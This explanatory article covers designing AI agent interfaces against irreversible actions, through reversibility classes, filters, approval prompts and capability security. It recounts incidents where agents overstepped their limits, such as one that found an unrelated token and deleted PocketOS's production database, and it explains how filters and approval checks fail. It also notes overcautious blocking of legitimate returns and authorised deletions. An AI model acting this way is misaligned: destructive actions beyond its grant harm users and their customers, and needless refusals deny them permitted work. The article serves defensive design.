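# Designing action interfaces so that AI agents cannot take irreversible actions

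## What makes an action irreversible, and what does it mean to leave it out of an interface?

An AI agent is a language model that operates other software in a loop, choosing an operation, reading the result and choosing again. Its action interface is everything it can act through, including its tools, the credentials those tools use and the commands they accept. Agents use these interfaces to edit code, handle customers' bookings and manage cloud servers, and some of their actions cannot be undone. Developers commonly guard against permanent damage by giving the model instructions or adding checks before each step. They can also design the interface so that it omits the damaging operation and no sequence of available steps can cause the same damage.

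### How an agent acts

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) defines an agent as an AI system with tools that let it take actions, such as running code or sending messages. The model only produces text, and a program around it, called the harness, carries out the actions. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes how this works in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness sends the model a prompt containing the user's request and a list of tools. The model returns either a final message or a tool call, which is a structured request such as "run `ls` and report the output". The harness runs the call, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again, repeating this until the model returns a final message.

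The default tool in Codex is a shell, a program that runs typed commands. Its definition has fields for the command, the working directory and a time limit. The definition does not distinguish a command that lists files from one that erases them, since both are valid values of the command field. Other tools come from outside servers, often over the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for offering tools to models. Codex runs its own shell in a sandbox, which restricts the files and networks a process can touch. Bolin notes that this sandbox does not cover MCP tools, whose servers must enforce their own limits.

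Whether a call succeeds depends on its credentials, which are the passwords, tokens or account rights under which it runs. A shell command normally has all the rights of the person who started the agent. Security engineers call this ambient authority, because nobody granted the program those rights for the specific task. Agents also come across credentials as they work. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives an example, adapted from Anthropic's log of incidents with its own agents, in which an agent met an authentication error and began searching environment variables and configuration files for other access tokens. An inventory of the interface that lists only its tools would have missed those tokens.

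A call's effects are the changes it makes outside the model, such as editing a file, sending an email or adding a row to a database. *Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) distinguishes the "world state" that these effects change from the agent's "epistemic state", meaning its conversation and everything the model has read. A harness can always cut the conversation back to an earlier point, but that doesn't unsend an email.

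### One deletion, three folders

An action is irreversible if the people it affects cannot get the earlier state back quickly and cheaply enough for their needs, using means that survive the action. Reversibility therefore depends both on the action and on who can restore the state, by when, at what cost and from which remaining copy.

Whether a call that deletes the file `ledger.csv` can be reversed depends on how the file is stored and who can restore it. If the folder is versioned, the storage service might keep old versions for thirty days and let the agent's own account restore them. The agent can then undo the deletion in a few seconds, but only within those thirty days. If only an administrator can restore old versions, a payroll run due within the hour may fail before anyone recovers the file. In an unversioned folder, the same call destroys the only copy unless someone saved the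 file elsewhere. The storage service may also keep a folder's backups with the originals and delete them together, as in the PocketOS deletion described in the next section, so finding a backup beforehand doesn't guarantee that the file can be recovered.

The text of the call is the same in every folder, so a check that reads only the text cannot tell these cases apart.

Zhai and colleagues sort actions into four classes: those that change nothing (which they call idempotent), reversible ones with an exact inverse, compensable ones that a further action can offset, and irreversible ones for which no compensation exists or the cost is prohibitive. They pair creating and deleting a file as exact inverses, but also list deleting unique data without a backup as irreversible. Both are right, because deleting a new, empty file undoes its creation, but creating a file undoes a deletion only if the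 contents still exist somewhere.

### Who assigns the class, and what changes it

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026), a November preprint, gives a finer scheme with five levels. The last column shows example tools and their labels, both taken from the preprint. Git is a program that keeps a history of changes to files.

| Class | What recovery takes | Suggested policy | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
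| R0, no effect | Nothing: no outside state changes | Act freely | `git_diff_staged`, which displays pending changes |
| R1, restorable | The earlier state is on record, the principal can write it back, and no outsider has seen the change | Act, then notify | `git_commit`, which adds changes to the history |
| R2, compensable | A known further action reaches an acceptable equivalent at a bounded cost | Ask, or draw on a pre-approved budget | `create_table`, which adds a table to a database |
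| R3, hard to recover | A person, an outside process or unbounded effort | Ask every time | `git_reset`, which clears the changes selected for the next commit |
| R4, irreversible | Nothing suffices: disclosure, or destruction beyond repair or compensation | Never act alone | `write_query`, which alters database records |

Only the principal's existing rights count. If the agent's account cannot restore the old state without somebody else's help, the action is not R1, even if there is a good backup. The condition about outsiders rules out the common mistake of treating a public message as reversible because it can be deleted, even though its readers still know what it said.

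The labels come from a registry of 536 tools on 20 MCP servers, which Waghmare and Sufi drafted with AI assistance. Each tool gets the class of its worst effect. Rules about the arguments can then lower the class for narrow, well-defined forms of the call. A database query that begins with `SELECT`, the usual command for reading data, does not qualify automatically, because it can call functions that write data. Unknown calls count as R4. An organisation using the scheme can override a label if it documents why. For example, it can treat a file edit as R1 if it declares which state it saves, how it would restore that state and how long it keeps the copy. The copy must exist before the call runs, and if the capture fails, the original class applies. No override can lower the class of a disclosure.

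Their experiments suggest that whether an action can be undone depends on context. Reopening a closed browser tab restored unsaved text in a plain text box in Chromium and Firefox, but not in Safari. Text in a rich-text editor was lost in all three. Git's documented undo for a commit worked in ordinary cases but failed to restore the markers of a merge in progress. In the file tests, a second writer edited the file after the agent did. Restoring the saved copy of the whole file erased the second writer's work in all eight trials. A three-way merge, which compares both versions with the saved original, kept that work when the two edits were in separate paragraphs and did not go ahead when they overlapped. An action that can be undone at first may therefore become irreversible after someone else edits the file, even if the backup hasn't changed.

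Sufi reviewed 150 of these labels and gave 148 ratings, of which 75 matched the registry, 67 were higher and six were lower. The match was worst for the 31 tools that the registry listed as restorable, which the suggested policy would let an agent use without asking. He left only one of them in that class. He mostly approved, in batches, ratings that an AI system had proposed, so these numbers don't measure accuracy or agreement between independent people. They do show how much a rating depends on assumptions that the label leaves out, mainly about who may have seen the change and who performs the recovery.

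The labels that come with MCP tools are even weaker, because each tool's author supplies them. An author can declare a tool read-only or destructive, and an undeclared tool counts as potentially destructive. The maintainers of the Model Context Protocol (2026) call these declarations hints and say client software should distrust them unless they come from a trusted server, because a server described as read-only can still delete files. When Waghmare and Sufi translated the hints into their own classes, 118 of 481 comparable tools got a different class from the one in the registry, and ten tools listed there as irreversible had read-only hints. The maintainers have yet to settle whether software should work out some labels at run time instead of fixing them in advance.

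Models can also assign these labels. Anthropic had Claude classify 998,481 tool calls from its public interface, and 0.8% appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. But a single call rarely shows whether another copy exists, so the figure is best taken as the share that look irreversible from the outside.

Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *POLAR*, replace the fixed class with a search for a way back. Before a call that would change something, their program looks for a sequence of further calls that would undo it, and scores each step φ between 0 and 1. A human curator writes down in advance how each tool relates to the others and attaches a confidence weight *w*:

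- If another tool exactly reverses this one, φ = *w*.
- If the tool can reverse its own effect under a stated condition, φ = *w* while the condition holds and 0 otherwise.
- If another tool compensates for it at some loss, φ = *w* × (1 − loss).
- If it uses up something irreplaceable, or has an effect outside the system, φ = 0.

A sequence's score is that of its lowest-scoring step, φ(π) = min φ(u), and the program refuses the call if the score is below 0.80 or if it finds no complete sequence. A compensable step with a weight of 0.95 and a loss of 0.10 scores 0.855 and passes. Adding a step that sends an email lowers the sequence's score to 0. In the airline domain that Kang and colleagues modelled, no tool exactly reverses another. For example, rebooking a cancelled flight only compensates for the cancellation, because it produces a new reservation number.

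The program accounts for context through a second layer, a record of the current state that it rebuilds at every turn from the database and the calls already made. The same call can therefore pass at one turn and fail at the next. A language model may draft the relations for a new tool, but they have no effect until the curator approves them. The program never executes the undo sequence or fully simulates the state after the call, so the sequence it finds is only a hypothesis about recovery.

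The evidence that this helps is thin. Kang and colleagues tested six models on simulated customer service in three domains, and average task reward rose in eight of the eighteen combinations of model and domain. Stronger models often did worse. In retail, the program blocked returns, exchanges and cancellations, which customers legitimately ask for. A test on one model in the airline domain is a bigger problem for the method, because refusing nearly every change did as well as the search. The program was allowed to use only exact inverses, and there were none to find, yet reward rose by 0.087, against 0.080 with the full set of relations. The team also acknowledges that task reward does not measure prevented harm.

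### Forbidden, or not there at all

A label does not prevent an action by itself. Waghmare and Sufi's classes are used by a gate that refers anything rated R2 or higher to a person, and POLAR's score is used to refuse operations. In both cases the operation stays in the interface behind a check. Such an operation is forbidden, meaning that it is possible but an instruction or a check rules it out. An outcome is structurally unavailable when no sequence of calls open to the agent produces it. Developers have four broad ways to prevent an action, and only one of them is meant to make the outcome structurally unavailable.

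The easiest way to prevent an irreversible action is to tell the model not to take it. This relies on the model understanding the instruction, seeing that it applies and following it every time. Anthropic states in the documentation for its coding agent, Claude Code, that instructions shape what the model tries to do but do not change what the harness allows. Even a cooperative model can misunderstand a request. In another Anthropic example, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches", and the agent issued a command to delete branches on the shared server, when the user may have meant only local ones. An instruction planted in something the agent reads can also trigger tools outside the agent's intended scope, which is why AWS's *Secure agent tool usage* lists relying only on the agent's own reasoning to limit tool access as a common fault.

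With a filter, the harness decides whether a call runs, instead of the model. It compares each call with a rule and refuses the ones that match. This works only if the rule catches the dangerous calls. A Claude Code rule against commands that begin with `git push` does not match `git -C . push`, which does the same thing. Anthropic warns that a rule of this kind "isn't a security boundary around the program". According to lecture slides from UT Austin, such rules also govern only tool calls, not the processes those calls start, so an agent that is allowed to run a script can run whatever the script contains.

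A model can do the filtering instead of a pattern, and it handles rewording better. But Anthropic's classifier let through 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had overstepped its instructions. In most of the misses the company examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as consent. Like patterns, these classifiers can also lack context, and Anthropic has since given its classifier the state of the repository before it evaluates commands that could discard unsaved work.

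Required approval replaces the filter with a person, and it relies on that person reading the request and understanding what it would do. Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic also paid 1,053 professional testers to work through a coding session, and swapped one prompt for a clearly dangerous command. The testers blocked 13.6% of these commands overall, with the rate falling from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after fifty or more prompts. The automated classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. The exact gap between the testers and the classifier should be treated with some caution, because the testers were not working on their own projects and Anthropic published the result to explain why it was dropping manual approval as the default. The decline over a session is harder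 to dismiss. Users also reject 39% of the plans Claude proposes, so they do scrutinise some requests, and approval probably works best where it is rare.

The remaining option is an interface through which the outcome cannot happen. Nobody has to recognise a dangerous call, and the model's intentions do not matter. This approach relies on a complete account of the routes to that outcome. Reach(*s*) is the set of states that some sequence of available calls can produce from the starting state *s*, and *B* is the set of states with an unrecoverable loss. The loss is structurally unavailable if Reach(*s*) and *B* have no state in common. This condition covers every sequence of available calls, whereas a filter checks one call at a time.

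Removing a tool therefore doesn't necessarily prevent the outcome it could cause. Claude Code lets a user deny a tool by its bare name, which hides it from the model, but an agent that loses a `delete_file` tool and keeps a shell can still delete files. Similarly, Anthropic notes that limiting the agent to a web-fetching tool with approved sites achieves little if the shell can run `curl`, a program that fetches any address. Bolin mentions that MCP servers can change their list of tools in the middle of a conversation, which can give the agent new ways to cause an outcome, so a finding that an outcome is out of reach holds only for the tools and credentials examined.

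A strict enough filter can have the same effect as leaving an action out of the interface. AWS recommends a default-deny policy, in which a gateway outside the model refuses every call that no rule permits. If the permitted calls are few and none of them can cause the loss, alone or in combination, the agent cannot cause it, even though the protection comes from a check. With a short allow list, developers have to be sure only about the listed calls, which is much easier than thinking of every harmful call for a deny list. If the allow list includes a shell, being sure about it is hopeless.

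Engineers have four main techniques for building such interfaces. Capability security gives the agent unforgeable references to particular resources, each valid only for stated uses, so the agent cannot touch anything it has no reference to. Typed tools replace free-form commands with calls whose parameters accept only permitted values, so the agent cannot write the destructive call. Rollback records the state before the agent acts, so someone can restore it. Commit protocols hold back the agent's effects until a later decision releases or discards them. Atomix, described in a later section, sorts effects into classes for this purpose.

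Rollback and commit protocols leave the operation in the interface but change what it does. The agent can still call "delete", but the call might hide the file for thirty days or add the deletion to a list that awaits release. Zhai and colleagues argue for such changes because a better planner or model cannot reduce the loss from an irreversible action after it has happened. Their proof follows directly from how they define the classes, so it clarifies the problem more than it shows anything new. Their practical advice to make tools reversible by default and put irreversible steps last is sound. The permanent operation still exists, as the command that empties the store of old versions or the one that releases the held effects. If the agent's credentials let it run that command, it can still cause the loss with one more call.

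## What happened when agents destroyed real data?

On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, which makes reservation and payment software for car rental businesses. The deletion took a single call and, according to the company, nine seconds. PocketOS's founder, Jeremy Crane, and its hosting provider, Railway, both published accounts of the incident, so it is better documented than most.

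The agent was Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 model. Much of the coverage blamed Claude, but Anthropic supplied only the model. Anysphere makes Cursor, the harness, as Information Age's *Gone in 9 seconds* points out.

Sources also differ on the date. Cape Argus (2026) quotes a 25 April post in which Crane dates the deletion to "yesterday afternoon", meaning 24 April. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1469* gives the same date. Cyber Security News' *AI Coding Agent Powered by Claude Opus 4.6 Deletes Production Database* (2026) gives "Friday, April 25", but 25 April was a Saturday.

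### From a test environment to the live database

Crane had the agent working on a routine task in PocketOS's staging environment, a separate copy of a system where engineers test changes before customers see them. The agent ran into a credential mismatch, meaning a login or key did not match what the system expected. According to Crane, it decided "entirely on its own initiative" to fix the mismatch by deleting a volume, Railway's name for the storage area that holds a service's data.

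Deleting a volume requires an access token, and the agent found one in a file unrelated to its task. According to heise online's *AI agent deletes data*, Crane had created the token so that Railway's command-line program could add and remove custom web domains. He says that nothing warned him it could also delete live data, and that he would never have stored it if he had known.

Crane's token in fact carried full rights over the account. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Railway's own write-up of the incident, Abdelwahab describes four levels of access. An account token gives access to everything in the customer's account, a workspace token to one workspace, and a project token to one project, which can be narrowed to a single environment. Outside apps can also ask the user for specific permissions through a login standard called OAuth. Abdelwahab concedes that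 Railway's process for creating tokens did not make the choice clear, and that the easiest option gave more access than the work required.

A narrower token might not have been enough, though. Account, workspace and project tokens differ in which projects they give access to, and Abdelwahab mentions no limit on the operations they allow. If the domains belonged to the live service, a project token for managing them would presumably have given access to its volumes too. Crane wanted a token for one kind of operation, and only the OAuth route, which Railway designed for other companies' apps, seems to offer anything like that.

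The agent used the token to delete a volume with one request to Railway's API, the interface programs use to give Railway instructions. Because the token was valid, Railway carried out the request immediately, as it would have for a customer's own deployment script.

Crane complained that Railway neither asked for a typed "DELETE" nor warned that the volume held production data. The agent could have typed the confirmation itself, so requiring one would probably have helped little unless it had to come from someone else. A warning about the volume's contents might have helped more, since the agent seems to have misunderstood what it was deleting.

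The evidence for that mistake is the explanation Crane later requested from the agent, quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Claude-powered AI coding agent deletes entire company database in 9 seconds* (2026). The agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment and had not checked whether other environments shared the volume. This explanation, which the press called a confession, is weak evidence about causes, because a model writes such a text after the event, in answer to a question that implies fault. But the agent could plausibly have made that guess, since a volume's identifier is just a string of letters and digits, and Abdelwahab acknowledges that the API can treat production and staging the same.

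Crane had written explicit safety rules into the project's configuration, in addition to Cursor's own, but the rules did not stop the agent. The Cursor rule that heise online describes forbids destructive Git commands unless the user asks for them. Read literally, it did not cover a request to Railway, which isn't a Git command.

The deletion also erased the backups, because Railway stored a volume's backups in the volume itself. This was in Railway's documentation, but Crane had not known it. The newest other copy he could find was three months old. PocketOS resumed work from that copy, which lacked the bookings and customer sign-ups made since, and Crane spent hours helping rental companies reconstruct their reservations from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails.

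Some readers told Crane that he had given the agent too much access. "Didn't give it access, it found it," he replied. Both descriptions fit. Crane had not given the agent a Railway token for this task, but the agent had ambient authority to read the files on the machine where it ran, including one that contained the token.

### What came back, and what Railway changed

The first reports described the loss as permanent. Tom's Hardware called the destruction "irretrievable", and heise online described a company carrying on with large gaps in its data, but both accounts predate the recovery. On 27 April, Crane posted that Railway's chief executive had told him the data was back. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) describes the restoration as "apparently in full", and Abdelwahab also writes that the customer has all its data.

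Abdelwahab does not specify which copy of the data Railway restored from. He writes that Railway keeps "disaster backups" at another site in case hardware fails or a data centre is lost, even for customers who have not set up backups. He also writes that the deletion made the customer's own backups look unavailable in the dashboard, which suggests that some of that data still existed.

Either way, neither Crane nor the agent could have restored the data. On Waghmare and Sufi's scale, the deletion was therefore R3, recoverable only through a person or an outside process, and not R4 as the first reports implied. The rental companies had customers to serve that weekend, when nobody could yet promise them that the data would return.

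Railway says this happened because it offered two routes for deleting a volume and had protected only one. A customer who deleted a volume in the dashboard, the website where people manage their services, had 48 hours to undo it. Deletion through the API was immediate and had no undo. Abdelwahab notes the irony that Railway had already built the safeguard, but the agent used an older route that lacked it.

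Railway then changed the API to match. Its *Changelog #0288* announced that volume deletions through the API are now soft deletes, which hide the data and keep it recoverable for 48 hours. The agent's exact request would now be handled this way. The company also delayed deleting the backups and promised to review how customers choose a token's scope.

Abdelwahab goes further and writes that the issue "can't happen moving forward", which is true of the one call. But in *Production Data Loss* (2026), a thread on Railway's support forum, a customer asked for help in May after accidentally replacing a database volume. The customer was told that a deleted volume can be restored within 48 hours through an emailed link, but that there was "no path forward" if they had wiped the volume instead, and that backups exist only if the customer turns them on.

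The thread does not mention an agent, but it is relevant because wiping a volume destroys the same data as deleting it, and the delay covers only deletion. An agent whose credentials permit a wipe could still cause a loss like PocketOS's with a single call. The reply also suggests that customers cannot rely on the disaster backups to recover from their own mistakes.

The replacement that Railway recommends has a similar gap. It is an MCP server that Railway runs for agents, with a fixed set of tools and short-lived tokens that the user approves in a browser. Abdelwahab writes that, because the tools are predefined, an agent cannot "go rogue", but they limit only what an agent does through them. The PocketOS agent did its damage through the raw API with a token it had found, and it could have done the same with a safe set of Railway tools installed. The new server's more useful property is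 that it leaves no token on the disk, which helps only once the customer has also removed the old ones.

### Linked folders, a lost edit and a syllabus

Reports of agents deleting data kept coming through 2026. *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes an Entire Season of Reality TV Show* (Gil, 2026) describes two cases from July. A Brazilian developer wrote that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had deleted his production database, and the investor Matt Shumer wrote that the same model had erased almost all the files on his Mac. In August, Claude Opus 5 deleted a developer's whole profile directory after mistaking it for a temporary backup, according to Tom's Hardware's *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev’s entire profile directory during routine backup*. Another developer lost 700 GB while testing safeguards against deletion, according to Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while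 testing deletion safeguards*. Stories like these often begin with one person's post, and the details are hard to check. Three later cases received wide coverage, and the evidence for them varies a great deal.

In the first, in September, Claude Code was repairing a project for analysing historical stock-options data. TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* reports that the agent deleted 48,218 files in 103 seconds. According to SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions*, most of the repairs had gone well until the agent came to rebuild a testing environment.

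That environment contained junctions, which are Windows pointers that make a folder appear in a second location. A program that clears a folder should remove any junctions inside it without touching the folders they point to. This program treated the junctions as ordinary folders, followed them into the live project and deleted what it found there. The French news report *Un agent IA Claude Code aurait supprimé en seulement 103 secondes* attributes the error to a clean-up script that the agent had written.

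The interface made this possible by letting the script run with permissions on the live files as well as the test folder. Checking each tool call would have shown only a command to run a clean-up script, with no mention of the live project. Only folder names separated the test data from the live data, and the junctions linked the two.

Git would normally have let the developer restore the files, but the deletion also damaged the project's local Git data and made the file history unrecoverable. Commenters criticised the developer for keeping no remote copy. As at PocketOS, the operation could also destroy the data needed to reverse it. This account remains an allegation. It rests on a single Reddit post, which its author has since deleted, and SC Media UK cites TechRadar as its source, so the separate articles don't independently confirm it.

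The October case may not involve an agent. On 14 October the Swedish newspaper *Aftonbladet*, citing unnamed sources, reported that the production company Mastiff had given an AI agent access to its server and that the agent had deleted the finished edit of the second season of the reality series *The Challenge Sverige*. Euronews' *Did an AI agent delete an entire season* (2026) repeated the newspaper's claim that hundreds of days of work were lost, but already described the AI's role as disputed. The broadcaster, TV4, first said that the cause was unclear. After investigating, it said the cause was "the human factor" and "not AI", as Gil reports. Priestley (2026), in *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series*, treats the denial as settling the matter. The case does not belong in a count of agent incidents, because the only evidence that an agent was responsible comes from anonymous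 sources.

The case is still informative about interfaces, because the weakness was the same whether a person or a program deleted the finished edit. Either could do so with access to the server, and the backup did not work. The raw footage survived, so only the editing was lost. TV4's programme director said that this made it "no problem", apart from the lost time. But the edit could not be redone before the series was due to start on 22 November, and TV4 has moved the premiere to 2027.

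In November William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, described losing files after he asked Claude to renumber pages. According to Tom's Hardware's *Rogue Claude AI tasked with renumbering pages*, Claude deleted a year of lecture notes on constitutional law and his entire current syllabus, and he later recovered the files through Dropbox. The task only required changing page numbers, but the interface allowed the agent to delete whole files.

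Dropbox, which syncs a folder with a copy on its own servers, limited the damage. When a user deletes a file from the folder, the service removes it from view everywhere but keeps the deleted version for a time. The agent was probably working only on the local folder, in which case it could not have erased the saved versions. Baude could get his notes back because a copy existed outside the agent's reach, which Crane and the options developer lacked. An agent signed in to Baude's Dropbox account might have been able to delete that copy too.

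### Thirty cases in which users lost control

News stories tend to cover large losses. In *Losing and Reclaiming Control*, Yan (2026) instead examined problem reports that users had filed publicly on GitHub, a code-sharing site, about the coding agents Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI. Yan asked which boundary each user had relied on when they let the agent work unsupervised, and what the software actually enforced.

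Yan chose the cases in two passes. An initial search returned 137 reports, of which Yan read 16 closely and kept 13. These gave 15 episodes, because one report contained three people's accounts. A broader search then returned 1,161 reports, which a script ranked by whether they mentioned a consequential action, an expectation of control, and an attempt to intervene or recover. Yan read the 90 highest-ranked new reports and kept another 15.

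To be included, a report had to show what the user was trying to do and what limit they expected. It also had to describe an action by the agent, or a change in how the user controlled it, that had real consequences. The agent must also have apparently crossed the expected limit, or an attempt to stop it or recover must have failed. Yan sorted the 30 episodes by the gap between the limit the user expected and what was enforced.

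| What went wrong | Episodes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The user understood a hard control correctly, and it did not hold | 3 | Gemini CLI listed 14 deny rules as active, and the agent then deleted a Git branch that they protected, twice |
| The control worked as built, but the user could not see what it covered or what enforced it | 17 | Claude Code loaded the safety rules in a subfolder only when the agent opened files with one particular tool |
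| The user relied on a written instruction as if software enforced it | 5 | A user asked to see old notes before any deletion, and Gemini CLI deleted thousands of current ones |
| The user did not know that the agent or a tool could do something | 5 | A user's sign-in email address appeared in ten local commits |

The other two broken controls were in Codex. One user set a filter to keep certain environment variables from the agent, but a cached copy of the shell's settings restored them. Another user capped an hourly schedule at 17 runs but counted 116 in the logs. That count is the user's own, whereas other people reproduced the failures of the filter and the deny rules.

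The much larger group of 17 matters more for design. In the subfolder case, Claude Code told the agent to prefer shell commands for reading and writing files, so its edits never triggered the rules. One edit put an invisible character into a file, and the user noticed only days later, after the corrupted version had reached the backups. The rules covered only one of the agent's two routes to the files, much as Railway's delay covered its dashboard but not its API. Yan concludes that making existing controls more reliable would not fix most of these failures, because users needed to see what each control covered. The same problem also stopped legitimate work. Codex's desktop app refused deletions that users had explicitly authorised, because a hidden setting overrode the visible one.

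PocketOS is not among the 30 episodes, but it would fit two of Yan's categories. Crane did not know what his token could do, and he relied on written rules that no software enforced. An agent can quickly go from a harmless operation to a destructive one when the interface offers both. In one case from the study, Claude Code tried to move some folders, but the move failed because the destination was not empty. It then force-deleted the originals, and the user lost five project directories. Earlier in the same session, it had moved files to the trash, where the user could have recovered them.

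In 16 of the 30 episodes, the user noticed only after damage had occurred. In nine, they noticed while the action was under way, and in five, after it had finished but before it had further effects. None of the reports describes anyone noticing beforehand, but Yan's inclusion rule would usually leave out cases where a user stopped a dangerous action early, because there would be no consequential action to report.

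Noticing in time did not always help either. Users' interventions fully contained the problem in six episodes, partly contained it in eight, and failed in eight more. Five users did not try, and three outcomes are unknown. One user typed "STOP" when Gemini CLI began making unrequested edits. The agent stopped editing but then ran a Git command to undo its changes, without checking whether the command would also discard unsaved work.

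Yan warns against reading these counts as rates. A rate would require the number of sessions in which nothing went wrong, which public problem reports don't include. The ranking favoured well-documented incidents, and the users were mostly experienced developers who chose to report in public. The 30 episodes are also not independent, because they come from 24 underlying technical problems. Yan coded every case alone, using categories that an AI assistant had helped to propose, and skipped a planned consistency check. Yan also did not record why the first 16 reports were chosen for close reading. More cases could well change the split between 3 and 17, since each of the last three batches of 30 reports contained technical problems not found in earlier ones.

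## How do capabilities limit what an agent can reach?

The PocketOS agent found its token through ambient authority, the rights a program has because of who started it. Capability security removes those rights. A program starts with no access to anything outside itself and can use only the resources it has been given references to. Each reference, called a capability, identifies a resource and grants the right to use it in stated ways. An agent whose only capability lets it read a database cannot delete the database, even if it decides to.

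Dennis and Van Horn of MIT introduced the word "capability" in 1966, according to *Early Capability Architectures*. They were designing a supervisor, the program that lets many people's computations share one machine. Each computation had a list of capabilities and referred to a block of memory or a device by its position on the list, so it could not refer to anything else. When it started another computation, it could pass on only rights it already had, and it could weaken them first, for instance by letting the new computation run a piece of code but not change it.

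*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) sets out eight design principles for this kind of protection. One, least privilege, gives every program only the rights its job requires. Saltzer and Schroeder valued it mainly because it limits the damage from accidents and errors, and the PocketOS deletion was an accident. Another, fail-safe defaults, refuses access unless a rule permits it. If someone forgets to write such a rule, a legitimate request fails and people soon notice, whereas in a system that allows access by default, a missing rule against a request may go unnoticed in normal use.

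### The compiler that overwrote the billing records

Most operating systems use access lists instead. Each file has a list of the accounts that may read or change it, and the system checks the list when a program asks for the file by name. The two methods can record the same facts. In a table with a row for each program and a column for each resource, an access list is a column and a capability list is a row. *Capability Myths Demolished*, by Miller, Yee and Shapiro, argues that the methods are no longer equivalent once programs start running and passing rights to each other.

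| | Access lists | Capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Where the rights are | With each resource | With each running program |
| How a program picks out a resource | By a name, which carries no rights | By the reference that carries the right |
| Who has the rights | Usually a user account, and so every program that user runs | One running program |
| Who can extend them | Anyone allowed to edit the resource's list | A program that has the reference and can reach the recipient |

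The second row explains an accident at Tymshare, which sold computer time in the 1970s. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells the story with some details changed. Tymshare kept a compiler, a program that translates other programs, in a directory called SYSX. Engineers let the compiler write to any file in SYSX so that it could record usage statistics in a file there called STAT. The directory also held the company's billing records, in a file called BILL.

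Users could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output, and one user named the billing file, BILL. The operating system checked that the compiler had permission to write to BILL and let it overwrite the records, but nothing checked whether the user had permission.

Hardy found no good fix within the existing system. The compiler could not refuse every file name in SYSX, because some users had legitimate reasons to write there, and a special rule for BILL would have left the other sensitive files exposed. The engineers added a command that let the compiler specify whether it was using its own rights or the user's. But some applications soon needed more than two sets of rights, and the problem also involved resources other than files.

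With capabilities, the compiler has a reference to STAT, and the user passes it a reference to the output file. A user with no reference to BILL cannot pass one. The compiler no longer handles file names, so it cannot combine the user's choice of file with its own permission to write. Hardy also remarked that capability systems usually turned out smaller than equivalent systems with access lists. That claim deserves some caution because he was promoting KeyKOS, his company's capability-based operating system, but the argument about the compiler doesn't depend on it.

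A confused deputy is a program that, like this compiler, has rights from several sources and uses one of those rights for the wrong purpose. AI agents are in this position almost constantly, because they receive file names, web addresses and account numbers from the user, from web pages and from the results of earlier calls, and act on all of them with the same rights. *Robust Composition* (Miller, 2006) treats the problem as a general hazard of combining programs written by different people, since the programs may damage one another in ways nobody foresaw.

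### References instead of names

A program needs fewer rights if it receives open files instead of file names. *Paradigm Regained*, by Miller and Shapiro, compares two Unix commands that both copy a file. In `cp foo.txt bar.txt`, the program receives two file names as text. These could be any names, so `cp` must be able to open any file its user can open. In `cat < foo.txt > bar.txt`, the shell opens the two files and passes them to `cat`. `cat` needs no other rights to copy the file, although Unix gives it the user's rights anyway.

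A harness that accepts shell commands as text has the same problem as `cp`, which takes file names as text. Whatever runs the command needs rights to everything the model might legitimately name. Applying least privilege to a free-form shell therefore achieves little, so developers have to change how the agent refers to resources.

A capability must also be unforgeable, meaning that a program can receive one but cannot make one up. An operating system can ensure this by keeping each program's list of references itself and telling the program only their positions, since a position refers only to an entry in that program's own list. A programming language can do it by never letting code turn a number into a reference. API tokens are weaker because they are strings, so anyone who sees one can copy and use it, and any channel that carries text can carry a token. Miller and Shapiro's model keeps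 references separate from data for this reason.

Language models read and write only text, so if the harness puts a capability token in the prompt, the model can copy it into a file, an email or another agent's instructions. The harness can instead keep the token out of the prompt and give the model a local label such as "ledger", which is useless outside that harness.

Passing a capability to another program is called delegation. If Alice, Bob and Carol are programs, Alice can give Bob access to Carol only if she already has references to both of them. This rule limits how far rights can spread, and Miller and Shapiro summarise it as "only connectivity begets connectivity". Suppose a developer draws every program and resource as a point and every reference as an arrow. If no path of arrows connects the agent's part of the drawing to the production database, the agent can never reach the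 database, however it behaves. If there is a path, whether the agent can reach the database depends on what the programs along the path do.

### A storage service without delete

The programs along a path can be built to pass on weaker capabilities than they receive, which is called attenuation. The pseudocode below wraps a storage service that can read, write and delete files in an interface that can only read and append.

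```
function make_store(files):
    return object with
        read(name):         return files[name], or "" if there is none
        write(name, text):  files[name] = text
        delete(name):       remove files[name]

function make_append_only(store):
    return object with
        read(name):         return store.read(name)
        append(name, text): store.write(name, store.read(name) + text)

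store = make_store(company_files)
log   = make_append_only(store)
run_agent(tools = [log])
```

The wrapper doesn't expose `write` or `delete`, because overwriting a file with empty text also destroys its contents. Internally, it uses `write` only to store the old text with new text added.

The agent starts with one reference, `log`, which supports two operations. `read` returns text, which is not a reference, and `append` returns nothing, so after any number of calls the agent still has only `log` and cannot reach `store`. It can try to call `log.delete`, but that operation does not exist.

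This also shows that existing text survives. If a file contains the text *t* before a call, it contains either *t* or *t* followed by an addition afterwards. The same is true of every later call, so the original text remains in every state in Reach(*s*), the set of states the agent can produce. The agent can still add false entries or fill the disk. The wrapper must also finish each append before another write begins, because otherwise two appends could start from the same old text, and the second would erase what the first had added.

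The argument needs three assumptions, and typical agent setups break all of them.

- **The agent has no ambient authority.** A shell with the user's rights, or a storage password in a readable file, would let the agent delete the underlying files without using `log` at all.
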